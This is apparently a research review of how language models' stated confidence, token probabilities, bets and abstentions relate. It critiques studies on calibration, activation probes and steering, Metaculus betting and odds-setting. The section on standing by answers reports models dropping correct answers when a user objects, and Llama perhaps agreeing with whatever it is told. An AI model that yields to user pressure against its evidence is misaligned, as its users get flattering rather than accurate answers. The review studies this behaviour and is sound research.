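A reasoning model makes most of its uncertain choices before it writes the answer, such as which method to try, which fact to recall, and whether to use an intermediate result. Once the model has settled on an option in its trace, the answer token mostly repeats it, with a probability close to 1 whether or not another run would have reached the same option. AUROC depends only on the order of these probabilities, which therefore reflects much less of the model's uncertainty.

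Kumaran tried to avoid this problem by cutting off the trace at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the leading option already had an average probability above 0.99 at that point. On SuperGPQA, Gemini often had not settled on an option by then, and its token probability was near chance (0.52). Kumaran therefore read the probability after the full trace, which gave an AUROC of 0.58. HLE has no answer options, so the study used a probability calculated from the generated answer.

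Stated confidence has an advantage here because the model rates its answer after seeing the whole trace, including any hesitation, failed attempts and changes of mind. The other measure is a single probability from near the end of the trace. Sampling several traces and counting how often they agree might do better than either, but the experiment did not include that.

### A gap from thresholding alone

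The main objection to drawing conclusions from the gap is that a model produces one simply by following its confidence, and that gap can be as large as the one in the experiment. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model abstains when its confidence is below some cut-off. Its confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. The difference of 0.17 is about the average gap in the experiment, even though this model's confidence is purely an estimate of correctness.

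Kumaran accepts this point and addresses it with a second analysis, which uses token probability as a proxy for the evidence the model has for its answer. Within each combination, a linear regression predicts stated confidence from token probability. The residual, which is stated confidence minus this prediction, measures how much more or less confident the model was than its token probability would suggest. If the regression predicts 0.85 for an answer and the model stated 0.95, the residual is +0.10.

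Across the eight non-reasoning combinations, the part of labelled confidence not shared with token probability still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability not shared with stated confidence still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

The size of the effect varied a lot. In Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the residual kept about 90% of the labelled confidence's above-chance ability to predict abstention. In GPT-4o on the same questions it kept 17%, so the token probability already contained nearly all of the labels' information about the decision. Also controlling for correctness and question difficulty hardly changed these figures for the labelled scale.

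Kumaran concludes from this that stated confidence is largely a signal of *commit-readiness*, meaning how ready the model is to commit to an answer. On this view, the model chooses its answer using the evidence reflected in the token probabilities, then evaluates the answer afresh. That evaluation is more closely related to what the model will do than to whether the answer is right. Kumaran claims only that stated confidence contains less information about correctness than about the decision, not that it contains none.

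### What the residual can and cannot show

The residual analysis rules out less than it seems to. Kumaran compares two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, it is the model's evidence plus noise. In the second, it is the evidence plus a separate decision component unrelated to correctness. In both, the model abstains when the total is below a cut-off. Kumaran expects the residual to predict abstention only in the second account, reasoning that noise predicts nothing.

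But noise does affect the decision if it enters the total before the model applies its cut-off. Suppose the evidence for an answer is worth 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.6. The model commits if noise raises the total to 0.9 and abstains if noise lowers it to 0.5. Because this noise is unrelated to correctness, the residual would predict abstention but not correctness, as observed. The two accounts are mathematically the same, since both add something unrelated to correctness before the cut-off.

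The analysis rules out noise that affects only the report, such as a haphazard choice between two neighbouring labels. It also counts against the idea that the decision depends only on the token probability. But it cannot distinguish a signal of readiness to commit from an error-prone estimate of correctness that the model acts on. If a person misremembers a date and confidently bets on it, the bad estimate is enough to explain the bet, without a separate readiness to commit.

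Stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness under either interpretation, so the choice between them matters little to someone reading the number, but it matters more for training. If stated confidence is a bad estimate, better feedback about which answers were right should improve both the number and the decisions. If it is a report of something else, a model might learn to state better numbers without changing its decisions. Kumaran suggests training the internal state behind both the number and the decisions, which would make sense under either interpretation.

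Kumaran emphasizes the combinations where the residual's correctness AUROC fell below 0.5. In these combinations, answers with lower residual confidence were right more often, although the model abstained on them more. This is probably an artefact of tied ratings. When a model gives many answers the same rating, the regression still predicts lower ratings where token probability is lower, so the residual ranks those answers in reverse order of token probability. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro are the extreme case because nearly all of them were 100. Their raw AUROC for correctness was 0.50, but the residual's was 0.215, close to the 0.20 or so that would result from reversing token probability's ranking, which had an AUROC of about 0.80. The same effect lowers the residual's AUROC for abstention, so the figure of 0.64 may be too low.

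The analysis also depends on token probability being a good measure of the evidence. If it misses some of the evidence, the missing part stays in the residual and could drive abstention. The residual should then also predict correctness. Its median of 0.49 suggests it doesn't, though tied ratings lower that figure. The joint regressions are a better check, and in them stated confidence mostly added very little about correctness. The exceptions were Gemma 3 and Qwen on MMLU-Pro, where labelled confidence supplied 11% to 13% of the explained variation on its own. In the reasoning models, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its ability to predict abstention after controlling for token probability and correctness. But token probability is a poor measure of the evidence in those models, so controlling for it removes little of that evidence.

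Another problem is that the prompts for labelled confidence and for a decision begin with the same text: a sentence announcing a question and an answer the model previously provided, then the question, the options and "Your previous answer". Both then ask the model to judge that answer. The token probability comes from a different prompt, in which the model had not yet answered. The model's reaction to the shared text, such as a tendency to trust answers that look typical or that it takes to be its own, can make its rating and its decision agree even if that reaction is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models tend to trust answers presented as their own.

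The neutral prompt does not address this, because it removes the warning but keeps the shared opening. A more direct test would read a token probability from a prompt with that opening, such as P(True) for the previous answer. If that probability also had a large decision–truth gap, the gap would come from reviewing an answer rather than from stating confidence in words. The reverse test would have the model rate its confidence in the same reply as its answer, so that it states confidence without reviewing an earlier answer.

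### Activations in Gemma 4

Kumaran also tested whether Gemma 4's activations, the internal values it computes at each token, predict its later decision to abstain. The prompt contained a SimpleQA question and the answer Gemma had given, but no instruction about abstaining. Kumaran recorded the activations at the token just after the answer and trained two probes (linear classifiers) on them, one to predict whether the answer was correct and the other to predict whether Gemma would later abstain.

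The probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, and the probe for correctness reached 0.66. All three confidence signals together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that was missing from the ratings and the token probability. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the probes reached only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

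However, a large difference between the probes is to be expected. The model computes the decision itself, here without random sampling, and the text before the recorded token is much the same as the beginning of the later prompt, so a probe can in principle find nearly everything that goes into the decision. Whether an answer is right depends on the world, and if Gemma has learned a false date, its activations may contain no sign that the date is false. The probe for correctness did about as well as the three confidence signals combined, which may be close to the best that the information in the model allows. Still, the probes show that most of the decision is settled before the model receives the instruction to choose.

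The steering experiment tested whether activations linked to stated confidence can change the decision. To get a direction in activation space, Kumaran averaged the activations for the 100 answers with the highest labelled confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran then removed its overlap with the corresponding direction for token probability, and added or subtracted the rest when Gemma 4 chose between committing and abstaining.

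On 200 other questions, pushing Gemma's activations towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence made it abstain slightly less, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. Pushing them along the direction specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained. Both signals are therefore linked to activity that can affect the decision, and neither effect can be fully explained by the other. Most of the change was towards more abstention. Kumaran reports no comparison with a random push of the same strength, which would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in general. Steering also doesn't establish what stated confidence is, because lowering a model's estimate that its answer is correct should make it abstain more as well. The test was not practical in Gemma 3 because the directions for the two signals were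 too similar to separate.

### Do answer logits behave like evidence?

The residual analysis assumes that token probabilities reflect evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using a model from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. They did not measure stated confidence.

In that model, an observer has to choose between two options. The stimulus favours one of them by an amount Δ, which is positive for the first option and negative for the second. The observer perceives it with some noise ε:

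d = Δ + ε

The sign of d determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines how likely the choice is to be right. For example, if Δ is +s or −s equally often and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the choice is right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2s|d|/σ²)). With s = σ = 1, that probability is 60% when d is 0.2 and 88% when d is 1.

Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the difference between the logits of the two answers behaves like d. With only two options, this difference contains the same information as the token probability normalised over them. They tested four predictions. Stronger evidence for an option should make the model choose it more often, and should shift the logit difference towards it. Among stimuli of equal strength, choices with a larger difference should be correct more often. Finally, as the stimulus gets stronger, the difference should grow on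 correct choices and shrink on errors.

The last prediction follows from the noise. If σ is 1 and Δ rises from 0.5 to 2, the average distance of d from zero rises from 1.0 to 2.1 on correct choices and falls from 0.64 to 0.37 on errors. When the evidence is strong, noise that pushes d to the wrong side usually pushes it only slightly past zero. This prediction is the most demanding of the four because a signal could predict correctness well without showing this pattern.

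The tasks were to pick the patch with more contrast, pick the larger circle, tell angular shapes from round ones and pick the city with more people. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3 Flash, though not every model did every task. Since a model always computes the same logits for the same image, the researchers produced the noise by varying irrelevant details such as the exact position of a circle.

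The predictions held in almost every case. In Gemma 3's contrast task, however, the logit difference on errors stayed flat instead of shrinking. The researchers left out Gemma 4's circle task because its accuracy was near chance. For the cities, Qwen was right only 62% of the time, and the logit difference had an AUROC of only 0.59 for correctness, yet it still grew with the evidence on correct choices and shrank on errors. A signal can therefore follow the predicted pattern and still be of little use for identifying wrong answers, because the evidence is poor.

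The pattern did not hold when the researchers blurred the images in CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes. The logit difference still helped to predict correctness after allowing for the amount of blur, but on errors it stayed flat or grew as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as unresolved. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the model of the observer no longer makes a definite prediction. This is reasonable, but it would also make a failure on complex questions hard to recognise.

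They also let Qwen abstain in the contrast task, telling it to do so unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. They chose 60% because the model almost always answered under more permissive prompts and almost always abstained under stricter ones. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials, and the answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues call this policy near-optimal, which is fair as a description of which answers it kept. On 91.6% of trials, its choice matched that of a rule that keeps only the answers with the largest logit differences, whereas two random selections of the same size would match on about 78%. But the policy was far too cautious for the stated threshold, since the answers Qwen withheld were right 91.2% of the time.

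The logit difference predicted these abstentions with an AUROC of 0.84, and it predicted correctness in the main contrast experiment with an AUROC of 0.91. This fits the earlier finding that token probabilities don't generally predict decisions better than they predict correctness. The support for using token probabilities as a stand-in for evidence is less direct, because the tests were mostly visual and had only two options, while the residual analysis used text questions with four or ten. Kumaran and colleagues also point out that the four predictions cannot show whether the logits represent a probability of being right or only the raw strength of the evidence, because both put the answers in the same order. An experiment to tell them apart would have to vary how reliable the evidence is separately from how strongly it favours one answer.

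## Betting on forecasts and standing by answers

A bet reveals more about a model's confidence than an abstention does, because it shows how much the model will stake as well as which side it takes. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared models' bets on future events with the probabilities the same models had given those events. They also tested whether models stand by their more confident answers when a user challenges them. They conclude that models often act against their own beliefs, but the betting results have other possible explanations.

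### From a forecast to a bet

The seven models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 366 questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events in politics, science and technology. Each question opened after the models' training data ended and had at least 100 forecasters.

The researchers measured the model's belief in two ways. For the token probability, they told the model to reply "T" if it thought the event would happen and "F" if it didn't, then divided the probability of "T" by the combined probability of "T" and "F". For the stated probability, they let the model analyse the question first, then had it give a number between 0 and 1 and repeat that number in a second turn.

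The model then received the market's probability and staked some of its $100 on Yes or No. In one version it had to maximise expected profit (linear utility), and in the other its utility was logarithmic, which makes the Kelly stake optimal. Metaculus collects forecasts rather than trades, so the "market price" was presumably the crowd's forecast.

One of the questions was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, with a price of 0.454 for Yes. Suppose a model had put the probability at 0.30. Yes is overpriced, and the Kelly stake on No is (0.454 − 0.30)/0.454 = 0.339, or $33.90 of the $100. Under linear utility, the best bet is the whole $100 on No.

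Pal and colleagues score a bet by its distance in dollars from the best bet, counting bets on one side as positive and bets on the other as negative. The table shows this distance for four possible bets under logarithmic utility, and each bet's expected profit if the probability of 0.30 is right.

| Bet | Distance from best bet | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $33.9 on No | 0 | +$9.6 |
| No bet | 33.9 | 0 |
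| $18.3 on Yes | 52.2 | −$6.2 |
| $100 on No | 66.1 | +$28.2 |

The $100 bet is on the right side, but it is further from the best bet than the $18.3 bet on the wrong side. Distance from the best bet therefore combines errors about which side to take with errors about how much to bet, so the researchers also counted how often the model bet on the side that matched its belief.

### How often bets matched beliefs

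For every combination of model, utility and measure of belief tested, the model bet on the side that matched its belief at most 79% of the time. The GPT models bet against their earlier probability more often than with it. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been, and further than the bets of someone who gives every event a 50% chance.

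A model can do worse than a policy of not betting even when it bets on the right side, because the best stake under logarithmic utility is small when belief and price are close. At a price of 0.454 and a belief of 0.48, the best stake is $4.8 on Yes. A model that stakes $18.3 on Yes misses this by $13.5, nearly three times as much as if it had not bet. Since stakes that are too large can produce this result, the direction result is stronger evidence of inconsistency.

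The models' bets agreed much better with each other. Pal and colleagues report a correlation of about 85–90% between the sides a model took under the two utilities. They conclude that the models act consistently, but that their actions don't follow from their beliefs. The agreement shows that the models weren't choosing sides at random, but it could come from a stable belief that differs from the earlier one, or from a habit such as favouring Yes.

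The researchers tested whether the models could turn a probability into a bet by having them bet on a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet in all four combinations of price and utility. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so under linear utility but missed the Kelly stake by $8 to $21. Llama chose the right side every time, but its stakes were off by $33 to $50. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of the four cases, so its Metaculus results may reflect an inability to do the task.

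The coin prompt miscalculates a Kelly bet. For a price of 0.25 and an estimate of 0.15, it gives a stake of $13.3 on No, which comes from dividing by 0.75, as for a bet on Yes. The correct stake is (0.25 − 0.15)/0.25 = 0.40, or $40. The mistake probably had little effect on the main results, because the stronger models staked the right amount anyway and the example in the printed Metaculus prompt is correct.

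The control is also easier than the real task. The probability of heads is known, and a price 25 points away from it makes the better side of the bet obvious. Passing shows that the stronger models can apply the betting rule to a known probability, but not that they arrive at the same probability each time they forecast an uncertain event.

The token probability is a doubtful measure of belief in this experiment. A model that gives an event a 30% chance should answer "F" every time, which makes its probability of "T" close to 0. If the price is 0.20, a bet on Yes is sensible because the model's real estimate is above the price, but it counts as inconsistent because the token probability is below it. The same can happen whenever the real estimate lies between the price and 50%. Stated probabilities don't have this problem, but the bets often didn't match them either.

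Pal and colleagues also report that models with better-calibrated token probabilities tended to bet less consistently. They measured calibration and forecasting accuracy (by Brier score) on 127 other Metaculus questions with known outcomes, then correlated each measure across models with how close the bets came to the best ones. A positive correlation means that the better forecasters bet more consistently.

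| Measure of belief | Utility | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Linear | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Token probability | Logarithmic | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Stated probability | Linear | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Stated probability | Logarithmic | 0.11 | 0.64 |

With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and none of these does. Even a real negative correlation with calibration might have a harmless cause. Well-calibrated forecasts are likely to be close to the crowd's, and when a model's belief and the price are only a few points apart, a small change in that belief is enough to switch the side it bets on.

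### Whether the price changed the belief

The models were given the market price only when they bet, and the researchers compared each bet with a probability obtained before then. A model that revised its forecast in response to the price and bet according to the new forecast would therefore count as inconsistent.

The model would have had good reason to change its forecast, because the forecasters knew about events after its training data ended. The weight the price deserves also depends on what the researchers told the model about it. They say in the main text that they stressed that the market was fair and arbitrage-free, but in the prompts they print, they call it inefficient and warn that it may not reflect the true odds. The two descriptions are compatible if "fair" means only that the payouts match the price, but the second gives a model less reason to adopt the crowd's forecast.

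Other work suggests that models do use such information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models' forecasts were close to the market's when the prompt included market data. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether certain words would come up in companies' earnings calls. Models made better-calibrated forecasts when they treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate.

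However, moving towards the price would not alone explain the results. Suppose the model that first said 0.30 gives equal weight to the price of 0.454 and arrives at 0.377. It should still bet on No, but stake $17.0 instead of $33.9. Whatever weight it gives the price, its estimate stays on the same side of the price, and its Kelly stake lies between zero and the original stake. It would therefore never bet against its earlier belief, and its bets would never be further from the best bet than no bet at all.

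A model can also revise its estimate in a way that changes which side it should bet on. Suppose it starts with no reason to favour either outcome, gives an event a 60% chance, then sees a price of 0.70 and treats the two as independent evidence. It should multiply the odds, 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, which gives a probability of 78%. It should now bet on Yes at 0.70, although its first estimate favoured No. It is unclear how often models reason like this. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, models that had the market data mostly remained less confident than the market about outcomes priced as almost certain, so they don't seem to regularly give more extreme probabilities than the market.

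Models may also revise their beliefs badly, as another experiment by Pal and colleagues suggests. They gave the models some of a patient's measurements, read the token probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and read it again. They also asked how likely the new measurements E would be with diabetes (D) and without it (not D), and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability should have been:

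P(D | E) = P(E | D) · P(D) / [P(E | D) · P(D) + P(E | not D) · P(not D)]

All the terms also depend on the measurements the model already had. If the first probability is 0.30, and the new measurements have a probability of 0.6 if the person has diabetes and 0.2 if not, the second probability should be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14) = 0.56.

The mean squared difference between the models' second probability and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama, or typically about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. In every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, although the model had more information. These were again token probabilities of "T" and "F", which can exaggerate such differences. Still, a model that handles new evidence this poorly could easily end up on the wrong side of a price it has just seen. That would be a failure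 to update sensibly, but the bet could still follow the model's belief at that moment.

Besides the price, new reasoning could also change the estimate. The bet prompt told the model to form its own estimate first, so it may have reasoned its way to a different number. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measured this kind of variation in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model reasoned about the same case five times and was asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning.

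Such variation can make consistent bets look inconsistent. Suppose a model's estimates for a question average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the price is 0.454. Two independent estimates then fall on the same side of the price only 56% of the time. If the average is 0.30 instead, they do so 88% of the time. The direction measure counts both questions equally. It also treats a switch from 0.44 to 0.46, which hardly matters, the same as a switch from 0.10 to 0.80.

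The GPT models' match fell below 50%, which random variation alone would not cause. Something must have pushed their bets systematically to one side, and it could be the price or the worked example. The only worked example in the printed Metaculus prompt is a bet on Yes by someone whose estimate is ten points above the market, while the coin prompt had an example for each side. If a model followed the Metaculus example too closely and its earlier probabilities were mostly below the price, most of its bets would contradict those probabilities. This explanation would also fit the strong agreement between its linear and logarithmic bets.

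The models also had to bet. When a model's estimate equalled the price, neither side was a better bet by that estimate, but the model's choice still counted as a match or a mismatch. Having to bet explains less about the distances, since a model with little reason to bet could have staked only a cent.

The experiment shows that an earlier probability is a poor guide to how these models bet once they see a market forecast, which is useful to know for anyone who vets a trading system by asking it for forecasts first. It doesn't show whether the models bet against what they believe at the time, because they may have changed their estimates after seeing the price. The researchers could test this by comparing each bet with the estimate the model formed while betting, or by asking for a probability straight after showing the price.

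### Bets by newer models without a market forecast

Smolin and Wilder cite the Metaculus experiment as evidence of inconsistency and report much better agreement in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Their study used different questions and never showed the models a market forecast, so it isn't a replication.

The study used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment has the higher average result. Each case had 16 separate prompts, of which three asked how likely the event was and 13 asked for a decision.

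Four of the decisions were bets in which the model would gain 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event occurred and lose 1 point if it didn't. With a gain of 2 points, the bet is worth taking if the event's probability is above one third. Other prompts presented the same choice as an instruction to act above a probability of one third, or as a penalty twice as large for a missed case as for a false alarm. Each case came with all four sets of odds, so the odds gave no information about how likely the event was.

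The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the language model's belief, influences all 16 responses. For the most capable language models, this number put held-out responses in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When the researchers inferred the number from the stated probability alone, it retained over 90% of the above-chance performance in the best models. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary, and the decisions were harder to predict.

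The fitted model can predict a language model's decisions well even if the language model misapplies the stated odds, because it can learn that the language model always requires too high a probability. Smolin and Wilder therefore also estimated the probability at which each language model switched from declining to accepting. Of the three they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action in another framing, but the strongest models showed little of this difference. Smolin and Wilder note that this tendency could be risk aversion, which need not be irrational.

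RiskEval's models, by contrast, barely responded to penalties for wrong answers. The better results here could be due to newer models, or to the bets, which all had break-even probabilities of one third or lower. Bets with such low thresholds don't test whether a model will decline when it is 85% confident but needs to be 91% confident to break even.

The study also can't show whether the market price caused the mismatches on Metaculus, because the models changed along with the bets. But small models such as Gemma 3 4B responded inconsistently even without a market forecast to influence them, so some of the inconsistency Pal and colleagues found in their smaller models is probably real.

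### Standing by an answer

A user's challenge is also new information, so a model may reasonably become less confident after one. But if it gives every challenge the same weight, it should still keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The second experiment by Pal and colleagues tests only whether models do this, so it avoids the main problem with the bets.

The models answered 479 questions about the output of short programs, 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic. After each answer, the user objected, for example by saying that the answer was incorrect. The researchers recorded whether the model kept or changed its answer.

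They measured confidence separately, by having the model judge its own answer true or false and taking the token probability, as in P(True). For the three open models, they also measured sample agreement by generating 100 more answers and calculating the share that matched the original.

To score a model on a question set, they sorted its answers by confidence into ten bins, each holding a tenth of the answers. They then calculated the share of answers the model kept in each bin, and took the rank correlation between confidence and this share. A score of +1 means the share rises from each bin to the next, and −1 means it falls each time. The first four columns of numbers in the table use token probabilities.

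| Model | Program output | SimpleQA | GPQA | GSM-Symbolic | Average, token probability | Average, sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.56 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.44 | – |
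| Mistral Small | 0.35 | 0.81 | −0.47 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | −0.89 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The GPT models, which had often bet against their forecasts, were the most consistent here. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the seven, scored only 0.44.

These scores are coarse. A model that keeps 50.0% of its answers in the lowest confidence bin and 0.1 percentage points more in each bin after that scores +1, although its confidence has almost no effect on whether it keeps an answer. A model whose shares rise from 5% to 95%, but with each neighbouring pair of bins swapped, scores lower, at 0.94. If the ten bins were in random order, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.33, so a single value such as Llama's 0.22 on GPQA is weak evidence of any relationship.

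How consistent a model appears depends heavily on how its confidence is measured. By token probability, Gemma is the most consistent of the three open models and Llama the least, but by sample agreement Mistral comes first and Gemma last. Switching from token probability to sample agreement raises Llama's score on SimpleQA from −0.89 to +0.64. On GPQA, the same switch raises Mistral's score from −0.47 to +0.76 and lowers Gemma's from 1.00 to 0.12.

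Llama's −0.89 is too far from zero to be noise. Llama was most likely to give up the answers it had just rated as true. Perhaps it tends to agree with any statement it is given, which would make it confirm its own answer when asked about it and then accept the user's objection.

Sample agreement has a different weakness: it comes close to measuring the outcome. A model that gives the same answer in 95 of 100 samples will probably give it again when told to reconsider, even if it doesn't use its confidence to decide. Some of the consistency found with this measure may therefore reflect only that repetition.

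A model may also keep an answer because it is correct, since reworking the problem can lead back to it. All seven models kept right answers more often than wrong ones on average, and confident answers are more often right. Pal and colleagues therefore also scored right and wrong answers separately. GPT-4o's average score was nearly the same for right answers (0.77) and wrong ones (0.75). Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.55 for right answers and −0.06 for wrong ones, but it made few mistakes on some of the sets, which leaves very few wrong answers in each bin.

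A model with a low score can still give up its wrong answers more often than its right ones when challenged. Averaged over the question sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 61% of its right answers and 27% of its wrong ones, while GPT-4o kept 77% and 60%. Most of Gemini's advantage comes from GSM-Symbolic, where it had only about 19 wrong answers and gave up all of them. On the other three sets, the gap between right and wrong answers was about 18 points for Gemini and 19 for GPT-4o. Even so, GPT-4o's decisions were more closely tied to its token probabilities.

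How often models changed their answers depended on the wording of the user's challenge, though blunter wording didn't always have more effect. Mistral kept 73% of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, 51% when asked to reconsider, and 43% when told the answer was wrong.

In one test, Pal and colleagues also tried to make the open models more consistent by adding a vector to their activations. They calculated the vector from the difference between cases where the model had kept its answer and cases where it had changed it. This raised Mistral's token-probability score on GPQA from −0.47 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56. They take this as a sign that models internally represent revision guided by confidence. This evidence is indirect, because the vector was based on whether the models changed their answers, not on how confident they were.

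Instructions had mixed effects. Telling the models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about others raised Llama's average score by sample agreement from 0.59 to 0.75, but raised its score by token probability only from 0.04 to 0.14. Requiring the models to state their confidence improved both of Mistral's scores. The same instruction raised Gemma's score by sample agreement from 0.57 to 0.83 but lowered its score by token probability from 0.76 to 0.67.

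## Stakes and odds chosen by the model

In the Metaculus experiment, somebody else set the price of each bet, and seeing that price may have changed the model's forecast. Two other experiments avoid this problem. In one, the model names the odds it considers fair, and in the other, it chooses how much to stake at even odds.

### Fair odds as a confidence report

Suppose a model names odds of o to 1 on its answer, so that whoever backs the answer risks o units to win 1. This is the same gamble as answering under a penalty of o, so the odds are fair when the probability p that the answer is correct equals the decision threshold:

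p = o / (1 + o).

Odds of 1 mean a 50% probability of being correct, odds of 2 mean 67%, odds of 4 mean 80% and odds of 99 mean 99%. A model that gives fair odds of 4 is in effect stating the penalty for a wrong answer at which it would be indifferent between answering and abstaining.

Bettors have a reason to name honest odds if someone else then chooses which side they take. Suppose a bettor is 80% sure of an answer. If they name odds of 9, they may have to back the answer, risking 9 to win 1, which has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0. If they name odds of 1, they may have to bet against the answer at even money, which has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Only odds of 4 give an expected value of zero on both sides.

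In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral for fair odds, but only on a set of 187 questions about causal judgement, using a prompt that covered both sides of the bet. They also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, recorded whether the models kept their answers when told to reconsider, and read the token probabilities of the two GPT models. Few studies have collected so many signals side by side, though these results, like the others from before 2025, describe older models.

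The odds were related to accuracy, and to the stated score, only for GPT-4o. The other signals did somewhat better. Models were more likely to keep correct answers than incorrect ones, although reconsidering often lowered their overall accuracy. The stated scores, which ran from 0 to 100, were much too high. Token probability only partly explained the models' confidence, and the study didn't compare it with the odds.

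The researchers processed the odds in two ways that limit what the comparison can show. First, when a model gave odds below 1, they inverted them, so 0.25 became 4. This makes sense if the model had confused odds for with odds against. The questions were also yes-or-no, so a model that gave its own answer a 20% chance should have given the other one. But if the model really doubted its answer, inverting the odds records that doubt as confidence. Second, the researchers split the odds into two groups at 2, which separates 1.9 from 2.1 (66% and 68%) and puts 2.1 in the same group as 99. An analysis of two groups can detect an association with accuracy, but it can't show whether answers given odds of 4 are right 80% of the time.

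The lack of a significant association between odds and accuracy for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral is weak evidence too. If a model answers 70% of 187 questions correctly and its odds split the questions into equal halves, accuracy in the two halves has to differ by about 13 percentage points to reach significance, so a modest relationship could easily be missed.

Since nobody took up the bets, the model had nothing to lose by giving a careless number. The odds are therefore closer to stated confidence in another format than to a choice signal. Unlike percentages, odds can be ambiguous, because bookmakers write them in several ways. In the decimal format, 1.25 means that a winning stake of 1 pays back 1.25 in total, which implies a probability of 80%. Read as odds of 1.25 to 1 on, the same number implies 56%.

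A model's decision to keep an answer can also conflict with its decision to bet on it. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, had 20 newer models say after each answer whether they would keep or withdraw it, and whether they would bet on it. Models that withdrew more of their wrong answers than their right ones also tended to bet more selectively, with a correlation of 0.88 across models. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew an answer but still bet on it in 32.6% of cases, while no other model did so in more than 0.6%. However, some of R1's replies may be missing from the data, since its published counts cover only 248 of the 524 questions and include no declined bets.

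### Stakes on other models' answers

Todasco's preregistered pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), had models choose how much to bet. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether six other models had answered 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. They saw each question and a short description of the answering model, but not its name. Four of the six answering models got 90% to 97% of the questions right, while Claude 3 Haiku got 38% and the small Gemma 2 2B got 22%.

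The bettors started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and were prompted to finish with as much as possible. Each of the four rounds had 25 questions and 150 predictions. The bettor had to stake between 1 and 100,000 coins on every prediction at even odds, and its total stakes in a round could not exceed its balance. After each round it learned which predictions had been right and its new balance. Each bettor completed the four rounds three times, for a total of 5,400 bets across all bettors.

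| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 644 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 1,710 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 1,879 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 168 | 98.8% |

Accuracy rises with the stake, and only two of the largest bets lost. But the largest bets make up only 3% of the total, and accuracy hardly differs between the two lowest bands, which contain most of the errors. The stake's AUROC for whether the prediction was correct, calculated from the four bands, is about 0.62, which is better than chance but far too low to identify errors reliably.

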